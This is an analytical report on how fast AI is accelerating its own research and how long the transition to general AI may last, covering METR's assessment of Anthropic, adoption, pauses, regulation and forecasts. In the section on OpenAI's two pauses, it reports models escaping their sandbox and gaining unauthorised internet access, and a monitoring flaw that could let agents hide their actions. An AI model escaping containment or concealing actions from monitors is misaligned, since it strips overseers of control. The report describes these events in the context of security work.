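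The early period may also be a poor baseline. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, almost a year into METR's baseline period, and the faster trend that Epoch AI found applies only to reasoning models. Some of the later speed could therefore be the normal pace of reasoning models, measured against an average that includes older models that improved more slowly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the switch to reasoning also caused a one-time jump in scores, which would have raised the baseline. METR's own reasons why its estimate might be too high include an unusually slow early period and AECI's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

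METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, and a doubling is a reasonable estimate for that company. However, the length of the transition depends more on the pace of the best models across the whole field than on one developer's pace, and 1.4 is the better guide to the field's pace.

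### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

Training compute grew no faster than before, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. To double the total growth rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they had supplied half of past progress, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

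Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, which means that

progress in algorithms = √(labour × research compute)

up to a constant. With no extra research compute, progress grows only with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Once AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, its help has to keep increasing to maintain that pace. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, each further improvement takes more work, and human staff numbers can't grow fast enough to make up for that. Cotra concludes that after several months of faster progress, AI may now have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten, though she calls this very uncertain.

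A tenfold gain in her sense is like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day, which is a bigger gain than having ten times as many employees.

Her reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but squaring the speed-up magnifies any error in that estimate. The table repeats her calculation for other estimates of the overall speed-up, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. It shows results assuming that algorithms supplied two-thirds of past progress, and then half. The middle row counts only the 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

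| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.72 times (AI's share at Anthropic) | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.3 to 6 times |
| 2 times (Cotra's starting point) | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |

The evidence is compatible with anything from a threefold to a tenfold gain in labour. Even a threefold gain would be a very large effect for a technology that could barely write a working program in 2020.

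### What the staff report

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave an even higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Cotra finds it surprising how close the figure is to her own estimate of ten.

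The match is less impressive than it looks. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". People are also bad at judging this kind of speed-up. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

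Those were the tools of early 2025. Today's are far better, but nobody has a good current measurement. METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 programmers, paying them $50 an hour and randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. By February it had reported that the spread of AI had made such comparisons harder to run.

Records of output can also be misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. An engineer whose AI writes eight versions of an experiment may learn little more than they would from one careful version.

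### How much of the speed-up comes from chips

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's research compute kept growing at its old pace, which Tadepalli argues is unlikely. If AI makes experiments easier to write, a sensible company buys more compute to run them or moves some over from other uses. If the price of compute stays constant, a company with K times as much labour does best to use K times as much research compute.

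Greenblatt's formula then attributes 55% of the joint effect to labour and 45% to compute. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to extra research compute, with the remaining 20% due to neither. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. If each extra chip costs Anthropic more than the last, or has to be diverted from serving paying customers, the company would add less compute and AI labour would account for more of the joint effect. For labour to account for 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. That seems too steep for a large customer ordering a year ahead, though perhaps not for one competing for scarce chips in 2026. Tadepalli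 also infers what Anthropic should have done, without figures for what it did.

Even if he is right about the chips, AI may still be the underlying cause. If a company buys chips only because AI has given it more ideas to test, METR could reasonably attribute the chips' effect to AI. The distinction matters more for the future, because a loop that depends on extra chips can run only as fast as a company can obtain them.

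Extra research compute would also lower Cotra's estimate. If labour and research compute both tripled, algorithms would improve three times as fast, and a ninefold gain in labour would not be needed. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano likewise find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, although their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

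### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The strongest evidence against a very large speed-up comes from records of how often AI succeeds at researchers' real tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for its internal research tasks by length. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI updated its own figures in November. Naam calculates that AI completed 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes in Google's data and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

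These times are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% success rate on four-hour tasks in early 2026. Naam estimates current horizons on those tests from scores on the Epoch index, using the rule that the horizon doubles with every five points. His estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than implied by the benchmark trend or by the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid automation.

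Much of the gap in levels arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while the programmers who set METR's task lengths may never have seen the project. This familiarity may make experts up to ten times faster. Dividing the benchmark figures by ten still leaves them three to four times too high, probably because real tasks have vaguer goals and no automatic test of success.

The slow growth is harder to explain away, but researchers may be giving AI more difficult work as it improves. Its success rate on 16-minute tasks could then stay flat even though it was doing much more. Companies could test this by giving old and new models the same set of past tasks. Until they do, Naam's data are a good reason to doubt forecasts that convert benchmark scores directly into months of unsupervised research, but a less reliable guide to how fast the models themselves are improving.

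AI that can only do short tasks could still speed up research a lot. A researcher can delegate dozens of these tasks a day, check the results and rerun the failures. Even a longer task that succeeds only half the time is worth delegating if checking takes a minute. But if a researcher spends a fifth of their time choosing ideas and interpreting results, and AI doesn't speed up that part, then even instant help with everything else makes them only five times as fast. A tenfold gain requires AI to speed up nearly everything, including the judgement calls, which seems unlikely while assistants need supervision every quarter of an hour.

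### How the findings fit together

Most of these findings are compatible if AI has multiplied research labour by closer to three or five than to ten. AI assistants that handle short tasks could have given Anthropic's researchers several times as much labour, and the company could have bought chips to test the extra ideas. Together with some catching up, this would be enough to double the growth of its benchmark scores. It also fits Cunningham's conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, because these gains could happen once and then level off.

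Cotra's tenfold estimate conflicts with this account. If she is right, researchers at Anthropic are getting far more out of AI than we would expect from OpenAI's and Google's task records, and a further improvement could have very large effects. Anthropic has not published comparable records, so it might be ahead of both companies. Naam fairly criticises Anthropic for not publishing them, because success rates by task length would reveal less to competitors than a list of its algorithms would.

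Cotra expects the speed-up to compound by default, because better models will help researchers more, but by Naam's figures that help is growing slowly where it matters. Thezvi reports that Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much research its models lead, expects Claude to lead most of it by mid-2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If the compounding view is right, algorithms should improve faster in 2027 than in 2026 even without faster growth in research compute. Faster improvement only where companies add chips would favor Tadepalli's explanation.

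Even a speed-up that never compounds would shorten the transition. The pace of progress on the Epoch index is roughly proportional to how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows each year, so the calculation for a 10,000-fold gap is easy to repeat, starting from the fast rate of 15-fold growth a year.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
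|---|---|---|
| None | 15 times | 3.4 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 44 times | 2.4 |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic) | 172 times | 1.8 |
| 3 times (high end for Anthropic) | 3,375 times | 1.1 |

A lasting doubling would therefore save about a year and a half if the gap is of that size, and about three years if the gap is 100 million. These savings apply to abilities that improve with effective compute. Learning on the job may need a new method. AI can help researchers test more candidate methods, but a real test of whether a model has learned from three months of work still takes months unless someone finds a quicker substitute.

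## Slow adoption and deliberate slowdowns

Slow adoption lengthens the transition mainly if general AI is defined by the work it does. If it is defined by ability, the transition ends when a company builds the first system that qualifies, even if nobody else uses it. Deliberate slowdowns can delay that first system, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only days or weeks. A slower pace that all the leading companies kept to could add a year or two, and a lasting worldwide limit on computing power could add five years or more.

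Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that AI would be as capable as all humans within two years but would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because new abilities take time to spread (Fortune, 2026). The transition would then be over by early 2028 if measured by what AI can do, but still under way in 2031 if measured by the work it does. Fortune notes that Amodei has a better record of predicting AI's abilities than its effects.

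### From invention to everyday use

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It distinguishes four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when people and firms decide to use those products. Diffusion, as Newman's *Lab vs. Life* summarises it, covers the changes to procedures, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

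Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Even enthusiastic adopters may not replace people. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than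 in 2016, when Hinton said that people should stop training them.

The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. Many doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. The adopters who matter most for AI progress are AI companies such as Anthropic, which face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so a hospital's caution does not slow their research.

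This reply seems right about ability but irrelevant to jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They expect slow effects even if abilities keep improving quickly, so a better model is not evidence against their view. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something like that happens.

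They did predict some limits on ability, writing that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events have disproved these predictions or soon will. The one about persuasion does look doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, although giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests. Evidence about these abilities does not show how fast organisations such as hospitals will reorganise to use AI.

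### Whether slow adoption could also delay ability

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim, which would mean adoption matters under any definition. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with the AI 2027 team for Asterisk in late 2025, they describe general AI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory by enlarging language models. It would have to learn from real use, which grows slowly. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could move the cars into harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

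The AI Futures Project answers that this argument assumes AI will always need far more experience than people do. A teenager learns to drive in a few months. If a model learned as efficiently, developers would not need two decades of careful road tests, and ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations might already contain much of what the model needs to know about people.

The underlying disagreement is about learning on the job, an ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. If developers find a method that lets a model learn from a few weeks of work, slow adoption will hardly delay general AI. Otherwise, models will need records of a great many jobs, and those records will accumulate only as fast as employers adopt the models. Both sides agree that AI will spread gradually until it can learn and adapt as well as the best people, and that if such a system arrived within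 ten years, things would not be normal at all.

Adoption also affects ability through money. Developers borrow against future revenue to buy chips, so disappointing sales would eventually mean smaller training runs.

### How much firms use AI, and what they get from it

People on both sides often cite the same professions. The AI Futures Project mentions a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys must have asked different questions. Counting users can also mislead, because many use AI very little. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

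*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. It may take less time, because adoption of useful technologies usually speeds up before it levels off. However, a firm can answer yes even if only one employee uses a chatbot to draft emails, so the share doesn't show how widely AI is used within each firm.

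Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits may take longer to show up, as they did with electric motors.

Programming is the best place to look for what happens after adoption, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Suppose writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and leaves the testing, the design decisions and the approvals alone, releases rise by 30%:

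1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3

The 36% is an illustrative figure chosen to fit the result, but it is plausible, so the study's result doesn't need an unusual explanation. Narayanan described the same pattern in a September 2026 note. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over any work that can be specified as a task, leaving people the work between those tasks, which is hard to describe but essential.

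That account describes the AI of 2026 well, but it is a weaker guide to general AI, which by most definitions could also do the work in between. Judging by the data, the transition would probably end several years later if general AI is defined by the work it actually does rather than by what it is able to do, and perhaps a decade or more later in medicine and other regulated fields.

### OpenAI's two pauses

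A company can delay its own progress by stopping training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed computing environment meant to contain it), the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

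In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. This time it also stopped using its most advanced models internally, so its researchers lost their best AI assistants. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October.

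OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web depends on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that an earlier review by the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

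The two pauses may have been worthwhile for security, but they delayed OpenAI by a little under a month at most, and it still released GPT-6 Astra in September. They probably barely delayed the field as a whole, because OpenAI's competitors could carry on and general AI arrives when the first company builds it.

### Why a pause delays AI by less than its length

While a company pauses training, the chips it has ordered keep arriving and its researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, it can start a larger training run with better algorithms than it could have before.

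At the fast rate used in earlier sections, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, of which 0.70 comes from training compute and 0.48 from better algorithms. If every developer stopped large training runs for a year, the delay in years would be the growth lost during that year, in orders of magnitude, divided by 1.18.

| What continues during a one-year pause | Growth lost (orders of magnitude) | Delay |
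|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and algorithm research, both at full speed | 0 | almost none |
| Chip purchases at full speed, algorithm research at half speed | 0.24 | 2.4 months |
| Both at half speed | 0.59 | 6 months |
| Neither | 1.18 | 12 months |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a short pause. Companies order chips long in advance, but researchers need large training runs to find out whether their ideas work at full size. A long pause would look more like the third row, because lenders would be reluctant to finance data centres that no one was allowed to use for training.

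The table leaves out a few things that would make a pause more effective. Developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next, and a company that skipped a generation might struggle with a model five times as large. More importantly, a pause also delays better AI research assistants. If these assistants are about to speed up research a great deal, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests they might, developers would lose more from a year without new ones than a year's progress at the old pace. They would lose even more if they stopped using existing models internally, as OpenAI did in September.

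### An agreed slower pace

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company, then companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and then countries would cooperate. ETV Bharat reports that he suggested METR as an evaluator, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

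At 15-fold growth a year, companies would cross the 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years. To delay that by one year, they would have to hold growth to about eightfold a year, and to delay it by two years, to about 5.5-fold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the agreement would have to cut annual growth in training compute from fivefold to 2.7-fold for the one-year delay, or to 1.8-fold for the two-year delay.

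The first of those limits is close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales. Developers will have to slow to about that rate anyway once they use most of the world's AI chips. An agreement that took effect in 2029 might gain much less than a year, because it would forbid growth that companies could no longer achieve. Restraint gains the most time if it begins while computing power is still growing quickly.

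The calculation is more favourable to Amodei if AI has already doubled the pace of progress. Crossing the gap would then take 1.7 years, and returning to the earlier pace would add another 1.7. That is almost exactly the delay he asked for, and nobody would have to stop training.

Nobody had agreed to a slower pace by November. Evaluators inside AI companies don't slow development by themselves, but they might make an agreement possible, because a company won't slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same. The METR assessment shows some of the difficulty of verification, since METR's staff had nearly three months inside Anthropic and the public still can't check most of their evidence. Training compute would be easier to monitor than algorithms, which a few researchers can improve without any visible change to a data centre.

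The White House Accord on Super Intelligence probably won't directly affect how long the transition lasts. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may improve its models, though an auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a board to pause.

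After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI 2027 team called for a pause in AI development or a substantially slower pace, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano called for a pause until security is much better and developers know how to make AI do what they intend, as thezvi reports.

### Binding law

Laws could remove the problem of trust, since they apply to everyone in a country. Most existing laws slow the use of AI rather than its development. American regulators have to approve medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, though the Union has postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028. A rule that a company must test a model for three months before releasing it would delay public access by up to three months. It would delay general AI very little if general AI is defined by ability,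 because the model would already exist.

A law could instead target the feedback from AI research. In his September note, Narayanan suggests regulating the closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people, which he thinks is a more practical target than computing power. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), which gives his personal views, Dean Ball of OpenAI also supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, though he opposes a general slowdown.

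The delay would depend on how much automation the law still allowed. In Davidson's main model, takeoff lasted about 12 years with human effort alone and about five when AI helped with research and the rest of the economy. Banning all such help might therefore add about seven years. Banning AI only from doing research without human supervision would add much less, and perhaps nothing until AI can do such research.

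Legislatures are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares them to Treebeard, the giant tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If most of the remaining transition took two years, a law that needed two years to pass and another year to take effect would come too late to affect most of it. A long transition would leave plenty of time for such a law.

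### Limits on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, although in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there in return for a quarter of the revenue. The controls slow Chinese developers' training runs and the experiments they use to develop algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. This gap doesn't directly measure the controls' effect, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend, and they shorten the lag by learning from published work and from other companies' models.

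If the controls left a Chinese developer with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, a rough estimate from the formula is that it would reach a given level about ten months later at the fast rate, or two years later if effective compute grew only threefold a year. A delay of between a few months and two years is therefore plausible for China. As long as American companies are ahead, the controls do not delay the first general AI, and they could bring it slightly closer by leaving more chips for American buyers.

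A worldwide limit would slow the transition far more. If governments froze the size of the largest training runs and algorithms still became three times more efficient every year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take 8.4 years instead of 3.4. If efficiency gains fell to 1.5-fold a year because researchers couldn't run large experiments, it would take about 23 years. Governments could monitor chip production more easily than research, because few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. But they would have to keep the limit in place for years while better algorithms made each permitted run more capable, and the temptation to cheat would grow as reaching a given capability took less computing power.

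### Why rivals find it hard to stop

A company that pauses alone gives up its lead without making the world much safer. If its nearest rival is three months behind, it can pause for about three months before that rival, which may be less careful, overtakes it. Each company might want everyone to slow down but still be unwilling to go first.

Anthropic is the clearest example. Its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier in the same weeks that Amodei was urging others to slow down. It was also preparing for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, which gave it little reason to tell investors that it would fall behind on purpose. Thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads Amodei's January essay as ruling out most restraint because others will go ahead regardless.

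Governments have the same problem. Amodei argued in that essay that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, and Semafor lists chip export controls among his remedies. The two aims conflict less if the lead is large. With a seven-month lead, American companies could together delay their work by about seven months before China caught up. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants would need China's agreement or a much larger lead.

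### The case against slowing down

Trump opposes slowing down. On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he said the United States was not going to put on the brakes. His main concern is competition with China.

Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that constant warnings of disaster discourage the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. He has also called the export controls a failure, because they shut Nvidia out of much of its Chinese market and encouraged China to develop its own chips. If that is right, limits on sales could shrink the American lead in the long run. Huang also has an obvious financial interest, since a slower pace would mean fewer sales of Nvidia's chips.

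Ball makes a more careful case. He worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead to policies that treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous, block progress in medicine, and ignore the costs to economic growth and national security. He compares this to climate campaigners who, in his view, went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

The medical argument is the most serious of these, because people will die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure sooner. But existing models would still be available if new ones came more slowly. Companies are still learning to use them, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, hospitals and drug regulators could spend years catching up with what AI can already do. Delaying the best models by a year would then delay most of the benefits by less than a year. This is less likely to hold for discoveries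 that require a more capable model, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

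## A few years or several decades: the scenarios and the forecasts

By December 2026, the transition had lasted six and a half years, counted from GPT-3. Forecasts of when it will end range from before 2028 into the next century. Much of that spread comes from different definitions of general AI, but forecasters also disagree about how chips, money, algorithms, AI's help with research and deliberate restraint will combine to set the pace.

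### Three ways the transition could go

We assume here that the transition ends when a system first matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work, even if no one uses it yet. The table shows what would probably have to be true for that to happen at each of three possible times.

| | By about 2029 | In the 2030s | Around 2050 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Performance per dollar keeps rising 30% to 50% a year | The same, and chips become the main source of extra computing power | Progress slows as transistors near their energy limit |
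| Scale | Training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year | Growth slows between 2028 and 2030 but doesn't stop | Spending stalls, or larger models stop helping much |
| Algorithms | At least threefold gains a year, and a way to learn on the job by about 2028 | Threefold gains a year, with learning on the job solved in the early or middle 2030s | Small gains, or a missing method that takes decades to find |
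| Feedback from AI research | Keeps growing | Gives a boost, then levels off | Helps little with the missing ideas |
| Restraint | Pauses of a few weeks | A delay of a year or two | Possibly a lasting worldwide limit |

The transition could end by 2029 only if the recent pace holds. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise about 3,400-fold in three years, which is not quite enough to cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap. With the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found across all developers, it would rise almost 90,000-fold. But the gap starts where AI can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, and nobody can tell whether AI has reached that point. A bigger doubt is whether AI will be able to learn on the job in time, because a new method usually takes a year or more to reach wide use.

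OpenAI's records of its own research tasks offer a way to test forecasts that the transition will end by 2029. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The ratio of successes to failures therefore rose about 3.6-fold in seven months. If it keeps rising at that rate, the agents will complete 80% of such tasks by about September 2027. A success rate still near 50% at the end of 2027 would be evidence against those forecasts, unless researchers had started giving the agents much harder work.

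The transition could last into the 2030s even without a major setback. Suppose AI can already do a fifth of cognitive tasks, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year until the end of 2029. Spending then stops rising, but chips and algorithms keep improving, so growth slows to 4.5-fold a year. Even if general AI needs 100 million times as much effective compute, the largest gap Davidson thought plausible, the transition would end in late 2036. If a model in 2028 improved at a real job over several months, as a new employee does, that would suggest an earlier end. If the Epoch Capabilities Index almost stopped rising once spending levelled off, that would suggest a later one.

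Slow growth in compute alone is unlikely to extend the transition to 2050. If algorithms also improved only 1.5-fold a year after 2029, the gap of 100 million would close around 2042. A longer transition would require another obstacle, such as an ability that no amount of compute can supply, a lasting limit on training runs, or AI being much further from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks than it appears.

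Sceptics think there is such an obstacle. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) wrote in June that general AI is not close and will not come this decade, though the transition could still end in the 2030s on that view. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that when Elon Musk declared in November that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions and that robots can't do what an eight-year-old can do without training. These examples are relevant to the date only if general AI has to include physical skills.

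AI that could do research without supervision would be the best evidence that the transition will end before mid-century. Companies could then set millions of these systems to work on memory and learning, and it would be hard to explain why solving those problems took decades.

### Extending METR's time horizon

The shortest forecasts draw heavily on METR's time-horizon series. METR tests each model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve falls to 50%. In the January 2026 version of the series, which used 228 tasks mostly from software and AI research, METR estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

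The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table projects each rate forward from Opus 4.5's horizon, counting a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a month of work | Horizon reaches a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
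| 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |

METR later lowered some recent figures by up to 20%, which would delay these dates by one or two months. The choice of trend matters more, since it moves the last column by two and a half years.

By the spring of 2026, METR's test had become too easy for the best models. To locate the 50% point accurately, METR needs enough tasks that a model fails about half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, a few results on the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours. Even for Opus 4.5, the estimate ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. METR therefore said only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and called any measurement above that unreliable.

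Longer tests are slow and expensive to build, because someone has to spend a month on a month-long task to find out how long it takes. METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, and the tasks have changed, but it fits the older data. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5, models would reach a 40-hour horizon in August 2026 on the 89-day trend and in December on the 131-day trend. Astra came out between those dates, in September.

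The models did much worse on tasks in the same update that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-year horizon would therefore mean a year of work with a clear goal and a checkable result. Naam's figures for real research tasks are far shorter than METR's, which also suggests that the dates in the table are too early for most jobs.

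### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones. An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating" AI, the only one of the three that would clearly end the transition, beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

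*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that the superhuman researcher will likely arrive in 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The team is calling for such a slowdown, so it hopes its dates will turn out wrong.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. By the team's calculation, AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August even the model of Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The team used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

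| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
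| Use only runs of the team's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree better than one might expect, but they share much of their evidence. Most draw on Anthropic's data, METR's report, or both, and outsiders can only partly check these sources. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that many of the people now sounding the alarm belong to a small, closely connected group. The February date is also fragile, since the forecast moved later when the team required its model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well.

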